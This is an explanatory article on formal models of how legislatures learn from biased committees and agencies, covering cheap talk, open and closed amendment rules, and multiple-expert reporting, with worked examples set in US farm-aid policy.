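# Informational theories of legislative committees and bureaucratic delegation

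## Why a legislature needs advice from experts it cannot fully trust

Informational theories of legislative committees and bureaucratic delegation are formal models, from political science and economics, of a common situation in government. The people with the authority to decide know less than their advisers, and the advisers want something different. A legislature is in this situation with its own committees, government agencies and outside advisers. Researchers use the models, most of them from the 1980s and later, to work out how much such advisers will reveal and which rules of procedure lead them to learn and reveal more.

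Suppose, for example, that farm income is about to fall, and that an agriculture committee has used hearings and crop forecasts to work out by how much. The other members of the chamber do not know how large the fall will be. Most members would like to give farmers aid in proportion to the fall. The committee's members would like to give somewhat more than that, however large the fall is, because many of their voters farm. The committee reports that the fall will be severe. This may be true, but the other members know that the committee would have been tempted to say the same about a moderate fall.

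The House Agriculture Committee was a committee of this kind in the early 1960s. The political scientist Charles O. Jones found that its members came disproportionately from districts that depended on farming, according to *Congressional Committees*, Evans's survey of the research. The committee had separate subcommittees for cotton, dairy products, livestock and feed grains. Committee members can also have real expertise. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987), the paper that began the informational theory of committees, draws on Richard Fenno's older study of the House Appropriations Committee, whose members spoke with respect of what their subcommittee chairmen knew. Fenno called a chairman's reputation for expertise a "strategic asset" in floor debates.

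### From committee to floor

In the US House of Representatives, a bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, rewrite the bill and vote to send it to the full chamber, or it may let the bill die. Committees sometimes reject even major bills in an open vote. In August 2026, the Senate Agriculture Committee voted down a farm bill in a partisan dispute over food stamp costs, though its chairman expected to try again after the summer recess (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026).

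A major House bill that survives its committee usually goes next to the Rules Committee, which drafts a special rule, a resolution that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The full chamber, or floor, votes on the special rule and then on the bill. Under an open rule the floor may change the committee's bill as it likes, while under a closed rule it must either pass the bill as it stands or keep the status quo.

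In July 2026 the House Budget Committee approved a package with up to $12 billion for farmers (Chipman 2026, *House Budget Committee OKs reconciliation 3.0, rejecting Democratic proposals*). On July 20 the Rules Committee voted 8–4 for a closed rule on a stopgap funding bill (Wicks 2026, *Daybreak July 21*). The next day the House voted 214–211 to take up both the package and the funding bill under a closed rule (Wicks 2026, *Daybreak July 22*). The House then narrowly passed the farm-aid package, which Miller, in *House passes $95B measure with ag aid, Senate outlook is shaky*, describes as a budget resolution worth $95 billion in all.

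The vote on the special rule is the odd step, because a majority votes to limit its own power to amend a bill. The Constitution lets each chamber write its own rules, so nobody can impose a closed rule on a majority of the House. Gilligan and Krehbiel trace the practice to the decades after the Civil War, when the House began to use a two-thirds vote to suspend its ordinary rules and pass major bills without amendment or even debate.

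A legislature still depends on experts after it passes a law. It cannot specify the right payment for every crop in every kind of bad year, so it sets an aim and some limits in the law and delegates the remaining choices to an agency. An agency is a body within the executive branch, such as the Department of Agriculture, whose permanent staff carry out the law and write detailed regulations under it. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), a farm bill text, delegates such choices in sections headed "Regulations" and "Duties of the Secretary". Agency staff know more about farm programmes than nearly any legislator, and they too may have their own view of what the programmes should do. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes this pattern as worldwide, with legislatures handing some of their authority to experts and then accepting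 what the experts propose.

### The state, the ideal points and the bias

In the models, the state θ is the fact that determines which policy is best and that only the expert can learn. In the farm case, it is the size of the fall in income, on a scale from 0 (no fall) to 1 (the worst anyone fears). Before the expert gives advice, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which means θ is uniform on 0 to 1. The policy is a, in this case the amount of aid, on the same scale. If 1 stands for $10 billion, then a = 0.3 means $3 billion.

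The principal is whoever has the authority to decide and needs the information. When the principal is a legislature, the models represent the whole floor by its median member. If members are ordered by how much aid they want, the amount the middle member wants can win a majority against any other. The principal's ideal point, the outcome it likes best, is a = θ. Its loss is (a − θ)², so an error twice as large causes four times the loss.

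The expert loses (a − θ − b)², so the expert's ideal point is θ + b, where b is the bias. With b = 0.1, the committee always wants $1 billion more than the floor would want if it knew the facts. Both sides want more aid when the fall is worse, and this shared interest makes any communication between them possible. They disagree only about the level of aid.

This set-up produces two kinds of loss. Informational loss is the harm to everyone from a policy that does not fit the state. Distributional loss is the harm to the principal from outcomes that lean, on average, towards the expert's ideal point. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) defines both exactly, using the error a − θ. Informational loss is the variance of this error, distributional loss is the square of its average, and the two add up to the principal's expected loss.

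### Why full honesty fails and vague messages work

The basic model of biased advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982). An expert learns θ and sends a message to the principal, who then picks a. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself lower the expert's payoff, the principal cannot verify it, and it does not bind anyone. The principal knows the expert's bias, b. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture solves the case with the losses given above, and the steps are short enough to follow in full.

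If the principal believes that the expert always reports the true state, θ, exactly, the expert has a reason to exaggerate. When θ is 0.4, the expert wants a policy of 0.5 and can get it by reporting 0.5. A principal who expects this could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the expert would add 0.2. The expert can offset any such discount, so the principal cannot believe exact reports.

Suppose the expert can send only two messages, "low" and "high", with a cutoff c between them. A principal who hears "low" knows only that θ lies between 0 and c, so the best response is the midpoint, c/2. After "high" the best response is (c + 1)/2. A cutoff of 0.5 fails. It would give policies of 0.25 and 0.75, but an expert who sees θ = 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and so says "high". The same is true for every state between 0.4 and 0.5. Once the principal understands this,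 "high" means "above 0.4" and the two policies shift to 0.2 and 0.7. But then the expert starts to say "high" from 0.35, and after the next adjustment from 0.325.

The slide stops at 0.3. There the principal picks 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert who sees exactly θ = 0.3 wants 0.4. The low policy is 0.25 below that and the high policy is 0.25 above it, so the expert loses 0.0625 either way and is indifferent. An expert who sees 0.2 wants 0.3, and is better off with 0.15 than with 0.65. An expert who sees 0.35 wants 0.45, and is better off with 0.65. Each has a selfish reason to use the right word. For any bias, the cutoff must satisfy

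c + b = ½ [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

Vagueness works because it prevents small exaggerations. The expert who sees 0.2 would like to report 0.3, but the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which overstates the value far more than the expert wants. Inventing a new word does not help, since the principal can treat any unfamiliar message as "low".

Even this crude advice, from an adviser with a known bias, removes more than 60 per cent of the principal's expected loss. When θ is uniform over an interval of width w and the principal picks the midpoint, the expected loss is w²/12. With no advice, the interval has width 1 and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages, the state falls in the lower interval with probability 0.3 and in the upper with probability 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031.

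A third message would not fit. For the expert to be indifferent at each cutoff, every interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1 that difference is 0.4, so three intervals would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the available width is only 1. In general, k intervals are possible only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). At b = ¼ two intervals are impossible, so the principal learns nothing. The table uses Battaglini and colleagues' formula for the principal's expected loss.

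| Bias b | Most intervals the expert can report | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 |

Sobel and Crawford proved the general version: the expert reports only which interval the state lies in, and closer preferences allow more informative reports. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori 2021) corrected part of the proof of the existence theorem, but the theorem still holds.) The model has several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone. At any level of bias, there is an equilibrium in which the expert's report contains no information and the principal ignores it. The figures in the table hold only if the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium.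 Sobel and Crawford show that, under further assumptions, both sides would prefer that equilibrium before the expert learns θ, which is a reason to expect it but does not guarantee it.

The principal's distrust leaves the expert worse off too. The principal's policy is right on average, so the distributional loss is zero and the principal's whole loss of 0.031 is informational. The expert bears the same 0.031 plus b² = 0.01, because the principal never shifts policy toward the expert's preference, for a total of 0.041. Under full honesty, the expert would lose only the 0.01. A committee with a bias of 0.1 would therefore commit in advance to telling the exact truth if it could.

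When a committee sends its bill to the floor under an open rule, the floor can rewrite it, so the bill is only advice, or what game theorists call cheap talk. Under a closed rule, the bill is no longer cheap talk because the floor must accept or reject it without amendment. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the floor can gain from this restriction, partly because a committee with more influence has more reason to study the subject.

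### Three accounts of why committees exist

Some scholars think committees exist to help members trade favours, rather than to supply information. On this distributive account, members from farm districts take the seats on agriculture, members from other districts take the seats that matter to their own voters, and each group supports the others' bills. The trades last because members keep their seats from one Congress to the next and defer to each committee on its own subject.

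In the informational account, committees serve the whole chamber, which sets them up to find out what its bills would do. Krehbiel developed this account in *Information and Legislative Organization* as a direct challenge to the vote-trading view. A chamber that wants information should prefer committees whose members hold views similar to its own, and should protect a committee's bills from amendment only where the committee's expertise is worth giving up the power to amend.

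In the partisan account, the majority party controls the committees. Its leaders give good seats to loyal members and use the committees to advance its bills and block those that would split the party.

Gaines, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *The Study of Legislative Committees*, call the three theories "not entirely incompatible" and think decades of testing have done little to settle which is right. One agriculture committee could plausibly do all three jobs in the same week.

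The models are hard to test because researchers rarely know what a committee knew. Judging whether a report was honest requires the true θ, which, as Battaglini and colleagues point out, field data seldom contain. Laboratory experiments are the most direct test because the experimenter draws θ and can compare every message with it, though the players are usually students playing for small sums. Voting records cover real legislators and many decades. Researchers can use them to check whether a committee's members vote differently from the rest of the chamber, although the answer depends heavily on how preferences are measured. They cannot tell from these records whether the committee shared what it knew. Records of special rules and the texts of statutes show how much authority legislatures gave away and to whom. The reasons are harder to recover, since a closed rule might protect expertise,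 a trade of favours or a party's programme. Court cases record an agency's stated reasons alongside a judge's view of them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, is unusual because it publishes its advice as numbers, some of which can later be compared with the true figures.

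## One committee: how a ban on amendments can pay for expertise

Since 1883 a simple majority of the House has been able to adopt a special rule, so a majority that votes for a closed rule gives up its power to amend by choice. Gilligan and Krehbiel explain this choice as a bargain in which the floor accepts bills that lean towards the committee's ideal point, and in return the committee learns more about its subject and shares more of what it learns.

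### The order of play

The floor moves first and chooses an open or a closed rule, which it cannot change later. The committee then decides whether to learn the state θ, which adds k to its loss. This k represents the burden of things like hearings, subpoenas and staff time. A k of 0.04 is as bad for the committee as a policy that misses its ideal point by 0.2. The floor sees whether the committee investigated, but not what it found. The committee then proposes a bill, and the floor makes the final decision under the rule it chose.

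Gilligan and Krehbiel set the status quo at 0.5, the policy an uninformed floor would pick. In the farm example, that is $5 billion of aid. If the committee learns nothing, the policy is 0.5 under either rule and the floor's expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

If the committee does learn θ, its bill under an open rule is cheap talk and reveals only which of N intervals the state lies in. The floor's expected loss is

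1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

At b = 0.05, N is 3 and the loss is 0.016.

### What the closed rule changes

Suppose a committee with b = 0.05 learns that θ is 0.8. It proposes 0.85, the policy it wants. The floor knows the committee's bias, so it subtracts 0.05 and concludes that θ is 0.8. It would prefer to cut the bill to 0.8, but under the closed rule it can only pass the bill or keep the status quo. The bill is 0.05 too high and the status quo is 0.3 too low, so the floor passes the bill. The committee has no reason to exaggerate, because an honest bill gets it exactly what it wants. Under an open rule, the floor would make the cut, and a committee that expected this would pad the bill.

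This works only if the status quo is bad enough. Suppose instead that θ is 0.52. The committee wants 0.57, but the floor would rather keep the status quo of 0.5. The committee is tempted to propose 0.63, as if θ were 0.58, because 0.63 is closer to 0.57 than 0.5 is. The floor therefore cannot trust a bill of 0.63 even when θ is 0.58.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the committee deals with this by proposing the same large bill, 0.7, for every state between 0.55 and 0.65. A committee that sees 0.55 wants 0.6, which is equally far from the status quo of 0.5 and the bill. A committee that sees a slightly lower state prefers the status quo to a bill that large, so the bill is a credible sign that θ is at least 0.55. Given this information, the floor is indifferent between the bill and the status quo, and by assumption passes the bill. When θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the status quo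 survives. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the floor learns θ exactly.

For a general bias, the states that the floor cannot pin down run from 0.5 − b to 0.5 + 3b, and the floor's expected loss is

b² + 16b³/3.

The first term is the distributional loss, since the average outcome is now at the committee's ideal point. The second is the informational loss. At b = 0.05 they are 0.0025 and 0.0007, for a total of about 0.003, which is about a fifth of the loss under an open rule. The floor spends $500 million more than it would like on average, but its typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from about $1.3 billion under the open rule to less than $600 million.

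The closed rule also gives the committee a stronger reason to study the subject. Under an open rule, learning θ helps the committee exactly as much as it helps the floor. At b = 0.05 that gain is 0.083 − 0.016 = 0.067, so the committee will learn θ if the effort lowers its utility by no more than 0.067. Under a closed rule, learning θ also lets the committee move the average outcome to its own ideal point, which raises the limit to 0.085. The difference is small because a committee with so little bias gains little from getting its way. With a larger bias, the closed rule can determine whether the committee studies the subject at all.

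### Moderate and extreme committees

The table applies Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas to four levels of bias. An uninformed floor loses 0.083 in every row.

| Bias b | Floor's loss, open rule, informed committee | Floor's loss, closed rule, informed committee | Most the committee will pay to learn, open rule | Most the committee will pay to learn, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.085 |
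| 0.16 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| 0.18 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| 0.22 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.075 |

At b = 0.05 the floor should choose the closed rule, however much effort (k) the research takes. If k is below 0.067, the committee does the research under either rule, and the floor loses 0.003 under the closed rule and 0.016 under the open rule. If k is between 0.067 and 0.085, the committee does the research only under the closed rule, and the floor loses 0.003 instead of 0.083. If k is higher still, the committee does no research under either rule, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

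At b = 0.18, whether the floor should ban amendments depends on the committee's cost of learning θ. If the cost is 0.02, the committee will learn θ even under an open rule. The floor is then better off keeping its power to amend, because it loses 0.053 under an open rule and 0.064 under a closed one. If the cost is 0.05, the committee will learn θ only under a closed rule. The floor then loses 0.064 under a closed rule and 0.083 under an open one, so it should give up amendments.

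At b = 0.22, the floor's loss under a closed rule is 0.105 by the formula, which is more than it would lose with no information. The committee knows a great deal but uses it to get outcomes too far from what the floor wants. The floor should keep the open rule even if the committee then learns nothing.

Proposition 7, Gilligan and Krehbiel's main result, covers every bias and every cost k of learning θ. Up to a bias of about 0.157, the floor does at least as well with a closed rule at any cost. Between about 0.157 and 0.201, it should choose the open rule if the committee would learn θ even under that rule, and the closed rule if not. Above 0.201, it should always choose the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that closed rules are rational under a wide range of conditions, and that their value to the floor falls as the committee's preferences move away from the floor's.

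The calculation assumes a status quo of 0.5, so a closed rule does not hurt the floor when the committee fails to acquire expertise. A closed rule can hurt the floor if the status quo is worse. Suppose there is no farm programme, so the status quo is 0, and an uninformed committee with b = 0.1 proposes 0.6. The floor would have chosen 0.5, but it passes 0.6 because that is much better than no programme. The committee has moved the policy 0.1 in its favour through its control of the agenda alone. Gilligan and Krehbiel's Proposition 4 covers this case, which gives a chamber reason to be wary of closed rules on subjects where doing nothing would be very harmful.

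### Very biased committees

The upper part of Proposition 7 has a problem when b is greater than 1/6. The committee proposes its single large bill for states up to 0.5 + 3b, which is then above 1, the highest value θ can take. At b = 0.22 the large bill would be 1.38, and the committee would propose it only when θ was between 0.72 and 1. The average state in that range is 0.86, which is closer to 0.5 than to 1.38, so the floor would reject the bill. The behaviour behind the figure of 0.105 is therefore not an equilibrium, and the figure of 0.064 at b = 0.18 fails for the same reason. The case for an open rule with a committee that would learn anyway still holds at b = 0.16, where the formula is valid, but only by 0.046 to 0.047.

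Krishna (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, a paper written with John Morgan, went back over the theory and reached a stronger conclusion. For a committee whose members all lean the same way, no rule gets all the information to the floor, but the closed rule gets more of it there than the open rule does. These gains outweigh the distributional losses however far apart the committee and the floor are. (The ranking changes for committees whose members have opposed biases.)

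Both results can come from the same game because the closed rule, like cheap talk, allows more than one equilibrium. Proposition 5 of the 1987 paper describes only one of them. In another, for b = 0.22, the committee proposes its own ideal point when θ is below 0.28, and the floor accepts. When θ is between 0.28 and about 0.37, the committee leaves the status quo in place. When θ is above about 0.37, the committee always proposes 0.69. The floor rejects any other bill above 0.5.

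Neither side can do better by departing from this pattern. A committee that sees 0.37 wants 0.59, about halfway between 0.5 and 0.69, so it is nearly indifferent between the two. A committee that sees a higher state prefers 0.69. The average state above 0.37 is also about 0.69, so the bill is the floor's best guess. The floor's expected loss is 0.037, far below 0.105 and also below the 0.069 it would lose under an open rule with an informed committee. Learning θ is worth up to 0.081 to the committee, compared with 0.014 under an open rule.

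So the closed rule looks better for very biased committees than Gilligan and Krehbiel thought, provided that the two sides settle on a good equilibrium, which the model doesn't guarantee. Bias still hurts the floor, which loses about twelve times as much with this committee as with the one at b = 0.05.

### Can the floor keep its promise?

These gains depend on the floor sticking to the closed rule after it has seen the bill. When the committee with b = 0.05 proposes 0.85, the floor learns that θ is 0.8. A simple majority could then revoke the closed rule, amend the bill to 0.8 and get exactly what it wants. A committee that expects this will not write an honest bill. It will send only the vague messages it would send under the open rule, and the floor will lose 0.016 instead of 0.003.

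The real House does not even promise in advance to ban amendments, since it normally adopts the special rule after the committee has produced its bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge that in their model the rule comes first.

*Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations* (Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu, 2012) concludes from earlier work that a majority that cannot commit itself will grant a closed rule only when the bill is close to what an open rule would have produced. One of the models it cites, from *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999), lets the majority choose the rule after seeing the bill and allows policy to have more than one dimension. A farm bill, for instance, might set both payment levels and the amount of land that farmers must leave unplanted.

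Banks found that with two or more dimensions the majority almost always chooses the closed rule, even though the outcome can be arbitrarily close to the open-rule outcome. A likely reason is that when a policy has several parts, some majority would nearly always want to change any given version. A committee can usually find a bill near the open-rule outcome that some majority prefers to it, and that majority will vote to protect the bill from amendment. If this is right, closed rules could be very common in a chamber whose committees gain almost nothing from them, and counting closed rules would be a poor way to measure committee power.

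Gilligan and Krehbiel defend their assumption by pointing out that the House gives much of its control over procedure to people who have reasons to keep its promises. Party leaders and members of the Rules Committee tend to be moderate and to have long careers in the House, so they have reputations to protect. Precedent also gives the Speaker control over who may offer a motion, which makes a revolt harder to organise. In 1900 Speaker Henderson told a member that he would recognise nobody without "some knowledge of what is going to be called up". A determined majority can still break a closed rule over one bill, but these arrangements make that harder.

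Majorities seem reluctant to override committees. A discharge petition lets a majority of the House take a bill away from a committee that has not reported it. Diermeier and colleagues report that members filed 540 such petitions between 1931 and 1998, and that only 26 ended in a successful vote, fewer than one for each two-year Congress. This is weak evidence for commitment, because revolts would also be rare if committees were careful not to give a majority much reason for one.

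Two later models try to explain why a majority would keep its word. In one, by Diermeier, the majority has a reputation to protect, because a chamber that breaks its promise to one committee cannot expect good work from committees later. Gilligan and Krehbiel had earlier suggested something similar, that the closed rules the House gave the Ways and Means Committee on tax bills for 42 years were a reward for good work. They suggested that the House withdrew this reward in the mid-1970s, when the committee had become larger, more junior and less predictable.

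The other model, by Callander, relies on complexity. In the simple model, the floor can infer everything the committee knows from a single bill by subtracting b. When the subject is complicated, the floor may see that a bill would work but not how a different bill would turn out. Amending the bill is then risky, so the majority leaves it alone out of self-interest.

Complexity also weakens the case for a closed rule when the committee's work improves only its own bill and the floor cannot use what the committee learned to write a different one. Under an open rule, the committee then has to make its bill good enough to beat whatever the floor could write for itself, whereas under a closed rule it only has to beat the status quo. The open rule may therefore give the committee more reason to work hard. Gilligan and Krehbiel's result applies to subjects where the committee mainly needs to learn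 a fact, such as the size of a fall in income, that would be equally useful for any bill.

Diermeier and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on expertise. In their model, every member starts with an equal chance of making the next proposal. Because delay hurts members, whoever gets that chance can pass a policy some way from the median member's ideal point. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so members who dislike the uncertainty agree to give the power to propose to a few of them. The median member may keep supporting this arrangement, even though it biases policy, because the alternative is a return to random selection. Restrictive rules could therefore last for decades even if committees know no more than other members.

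Gilligan and Krehbiel note that restrictive rules spread in the House between 1870 and 1900, when the economy was changing quickly and Congress was legislating on many unfamiliar subjects. The number of bills introduced rose from 37,409 in the decade to 1881 to 81,060 in the decade to 1901. Their theory predicts that a chamber will value informed committees most in such a period. But the party system was also changing, and more members were making a career of the House. Gilligan and Krehbiel admit that these causes are hard to separate.

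### Cheaper research and more moderate members

A closed rule is only one way to get an informed committee. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a chamber can also change the cost of research and the committee's bias.

Sometimes the closed rule is not enough. Suppose b is 0.05 and the committee's cost of learning θ, k, is 0.1. The committee gains at most 0.085 from learning θ, so it will not do the work under either rule. But the floor would gain 0.080 from an informed committee under a closed rule, which makes the joint gain 0.165, well above the cost. The committee ignores the floor's share when it decides. The chamber can solve this problem by paying for enough staff to bring the committee's cost below 0.085.

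Even if learning θ cost nothing, this committee would still have a reason to exaggerate, so the floor would still lose 0.016 under an open rule. A more moderate committee has less reason to exaggerate and, under an open rule, is willing to pay more for information. Reducing b from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the floor's loss from 0.031 to 0.016 under an open rule and from 0.015 to 0.003 under a closed rule.

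The House once tried all three remedies together. In the 1970s several sessions of Congress ended without a national energy law, despite wide demand for one. In 1977 the House set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Energy and gave it special staff, some of them borrowed from other committees. Its members included subcommittee chairmen from the committees that had been fighting over energy policy, and as a group it was more moderate on energy than many of those committees. When its bill reached the floor, the special rule allowed only amendments that the Ad Hoc Committee itself offered, and energy legislation passed. Gilligan and Krehbiel call the episode "more or less consistent with the model", and one case can support little more than that. Because the House changed the staff, the membership and the rule at the same time, nobody can tell which change mattered.

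A moderate committee may also be the wrong choice if it cannot gather information itself. In *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013) model a committee that must get its information from a biased lobbyist. The chamber can then do best with a biased committee, and whether it should use an open or a closed rule depends on how biased the lobbyist is.

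## Committees with opposed members: what two biased experts reveal

An agriculture committee may contain a farm-district member who wants more aid than the floor does and a member worried about the deficit who wants less. Gilligan and Krehbiel modelled such a heterogeneous committee in a second paper in 1989. Both members know θ. The farm member's ideal point is θ + b, and the budget member's is θ − b. They report separately and at the same time, and then the floor decides.

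A second expert helps because the floor can compare the two reports. A lone expert can exaggerate without being contradicted. When two reports conflict, the floor can respond in a way that leaves the liar worse off, but it cannot tell which expert lied, so it needs a response that would hurt either one.

Honest reports are easier to get when both experts lean the same way. If both want more aid than the floor does, the floor can follow the lower of the two reports. A member who expects the other to be honest then gains nothing by exaggerating. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to separate work by Krishna and Morgan. The method fails if the two can talk beforehand, because they can agree to inflate both reports and neither has a reason to break the agreement. A like-minded committee whose members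 coordinate their reports is therefore no better for the floor than a single expert.

### Two responses to a disagreement

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium under the open rule, the floor follows the reports if they agree. If they conflict, it ignores both and picks 0.5, the policy it would choose with no information.

Suppose b is 0.1 and θ is 0.9. The budget member wants a policy of 0.8. An honest report leads to 0.9, while contradicting the farm member leads to 0.5, which is much further from 0.8, so the budget member is honest. But if θ is 0.6, the budget member wants 0.5 and can get exactly that by contradicting the farm member. The farm member has the same incentive when θ is a little below 0.5. The floor therefore learns θ exactly unless it lies between 0.5 − 2b and 0.5 + 2b, in which case the floor learns only that θ is in that range. The floor's expected loss is 16b³/3. At b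 = 0.1 this is 0.0053, about a sixth of the 0.031 it would lose with one expert.

Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium does better because the floor's response depends on which two reports conflict. If the farm member reports 0.6 and the budget member reports 0.5, either θ is 0.5 and the farm member exaggerated, or θ is 0.6 and the budget member understated. Splitting the difference at 0.55 would reward the liar in both cases.

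With a policy of 0.4, neither member gains by lying. If θ is 0.5, the farm member wants 0.6, so 0.4 is worse for them than the honest outcome of 0.5. If θ is 0.6, the budget member wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.4 and the honest outcome of 0.6. A policy of 0.7 also works, but then the farm member is indifferent and the budget member does worse by lying. Any policy between 0.4 and 0.7 would give at least one of them a reason to lie.

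As long as b is at most ¼, the floor can find such a response to every possible conflict, both members report the truth in every state, and the floor loses nothing. For larger biases, the scale from 0 to 1 is too short, and Battaglini (1999) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that full revelation is impossible.

The members never give conflicting reports in this equilibrium, so the floor never has to carry out its threat, but the result still depends on what the floor would do if they did. A floor that picks 0.4 after hearing 0.5 and 0.6 must believe that θ is 0.4 on average, although neither expert reported this. Bayes' rule normally determines how the floor should revise its beliefs after a message, but it is undefined for events with zero probability, such as conflicting reports here, so the theorist may choose any belief. Gilligan and Krehbiel chose the simplest,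 that conflicting reports carry no information. Krishna and Morgan chose the beliefs that best deter lying. The two papers otherwise have the same players, preferences and open rule.

### Why the papers rank the rules differently

Under the closed rule, one member writes the bill and the other can only make a speech about it. In this example, the farm member writes it and the status quo is 0.5.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor passes the bill if the budget member speaks in support of it. For most states the farm member proposes θ + b, and the budget member supports this because the status quo would be worse. Sometimes the farm member has to compromise. With b = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, for example, the farm member wants 0.8, but the budget member wants 0.6 and would rather keep the status quo of 0.5 than accept anything above 0.7. The farm member therefore proposes 0.7. For states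 between 0.4 and 0.6, the status quo survives.

Krishna and Morgan again use a different test of agreement. In their equilibrium, the floor passes the bill only if the figure in the bill matches the figure in the speech. For most states that figure is θ, so policy does not lean towards the bill's author. Some information is still lost near the status quo, because the floor now has only two policies to choose from and cannot punish a liar with a third.

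The table gives the floor's losses in the two equilibria, as Battaglini and colleagues calculate them. The distributional loss under the open rule is zero in both papers, as it is with a single expert.

| Bias b and paper | Open rule, all informational | Closed rule, informational | Closed rule, distributional | Closed rule, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0053 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0073 |
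| 0.1, Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2, Gilligan and Krehbiel | 0.0427 | 0.0171 | 0.0016 | 0.0187 |
| 0.2, Krishna and Morgan | 0 | 0.0107 | 0 | 0.0107 |

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's analysis, the closed rule produces better information but shifts policy towards the bill's author. At a bias of b = 0.1, the shift outweighs the gain in information, so the floor should allow amendments. At b = 0.2, the gain outweighs the shift, so the floor should ban them. The two rules are equally good at b = 0.125. In Krishna and Morgan's analysis, the open rule is better at both b = 0.1 and b = 0.2 because it leaves the floor free to choose the policy that deters lying. They found that full revelation is also possible under a less restrictive "modified rule", in which both members propose bills and the floor chooses among the two bills and the status quo.

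Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule figures for b = 0.2 need a small correction because their formula fails above b = 1/6, as it does for a single committee. If the range of states with compromise bills stops at 1, the informational loss is 0.0183 and the distributional loss is 0.0020, for a total of 0.0203. The closed rule is still better. The distributional loss peaks at b = 0.125 and then falls because the bill's author has to compromise more often, although Battaglini and colleagues describe it as increasing with b.

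### Krehbiel's reply

Krehbiel replied in 2001 that Krishna and Morgan's fully revealing equilibrium was a much less plausible account of how committees inform a chamber. He also argued that it conflicted with studies of the House, which had found that committees with more diverse members received restrictive rules more often. Krishna and Morgan's results imply that such committees should work under open rules.

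Later theory supports the first objection. Battaglini supposed that each expert has a tiny chance of getting the facts wrong. Conflicting reports can then occur in equilibrium, so the floor uses Bayes' rule to interpret them. A floor that hears 0.5 and 0.6 will conclude that one expert has probably made a mistake, and will choose something in between. As the example showed, this compromise rewards lying. Battaglini proved that when policy has one dimension, no equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully survives this change, and no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives if both biases are large enough.

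*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) applies another test, proposed by Bagwell and Ramey, to a model in which lying carries a penalty. Under this test, the decision maker should not conclude that both experts lied when a single lie would explain the conflict between their reports. No equilibrium that is best for the decision maker passes the test in that model. The response of 0.4 to reports of 0.5 and 0.6 also fails it, because the floor would have to believe that both reports were false.

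Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium is easier to defend on this point. If the two members send unrelated reports whenever θ is near the middle, disagreement is normal, and a floor that hears conflicting reports is right to infer a middling θ and pick 0.5. But small differences in measurement would lead the floor to choices no sensible chamber would make, both in this equilibrium and under Krishna and Morgan's kind of punishment. Suppose b is 0.1 and two honest experts estimate θ at 0.91 and 0.90. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor would ignore both estimates and choose 0.5. Under Krishna and Morgan's kind of punishment, it would choose 0.71 or less if the farm member had the higher estimate.

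Krehbiel's second objection is weaker. The pattern in the House fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's model if "more diverse" means members are further apart, because the closed rule is better when b exceeds 0.125. For smaller biases, the open rule is better in their model too. A party leader might also restrict amendments to a divisive bill for reasons unrelated to information.

Krishna and Morgan's result is best read as the most an open rule could achieve. It undermines any claim that a chamber must ban amendments to learn from a divided committee, but it poorly predicts how a chamber would treat a real disagreement. Battaglini and colleagues used laboratory experiments to study which equilibrium people actually play.

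### Policies with more than one part

Disagreements between experts can stop being hard to interpret when policy has two parts. Battaglini (2002) showed that two experts can then typically reveal everything they know, however large their biases.

Suppose a farm bill sets both the level of payments and the amount of land that farmers must leave unplanted. The farm member wants higher payments than the floor does but agrees with it about land. A conservation member wants more land left unplanted but agrees with the floor about payments. In one state of the world, their ideal points might be as follows.

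| | Payments | Unplanted land |
|---|---|---|
| Floor's ideal point | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Farm member's ideal point | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Conservation member's ideal point | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Whose report the floor follows | Conservation member | Farm member |

On a graph with payments on the horizontal axis and land on the vertical axis, the farm member's ideal point lies directly to the right of the floor's, and the conservation member's lies directly above it. The floor lets the farm member move policy only up or down. The point on that vertical line closest to the farm member's ideal point is the floor's ideal point, so the farm member reports the right amount of land. The conservation member can move policy only left or right and reports the right payment level for the same reason.

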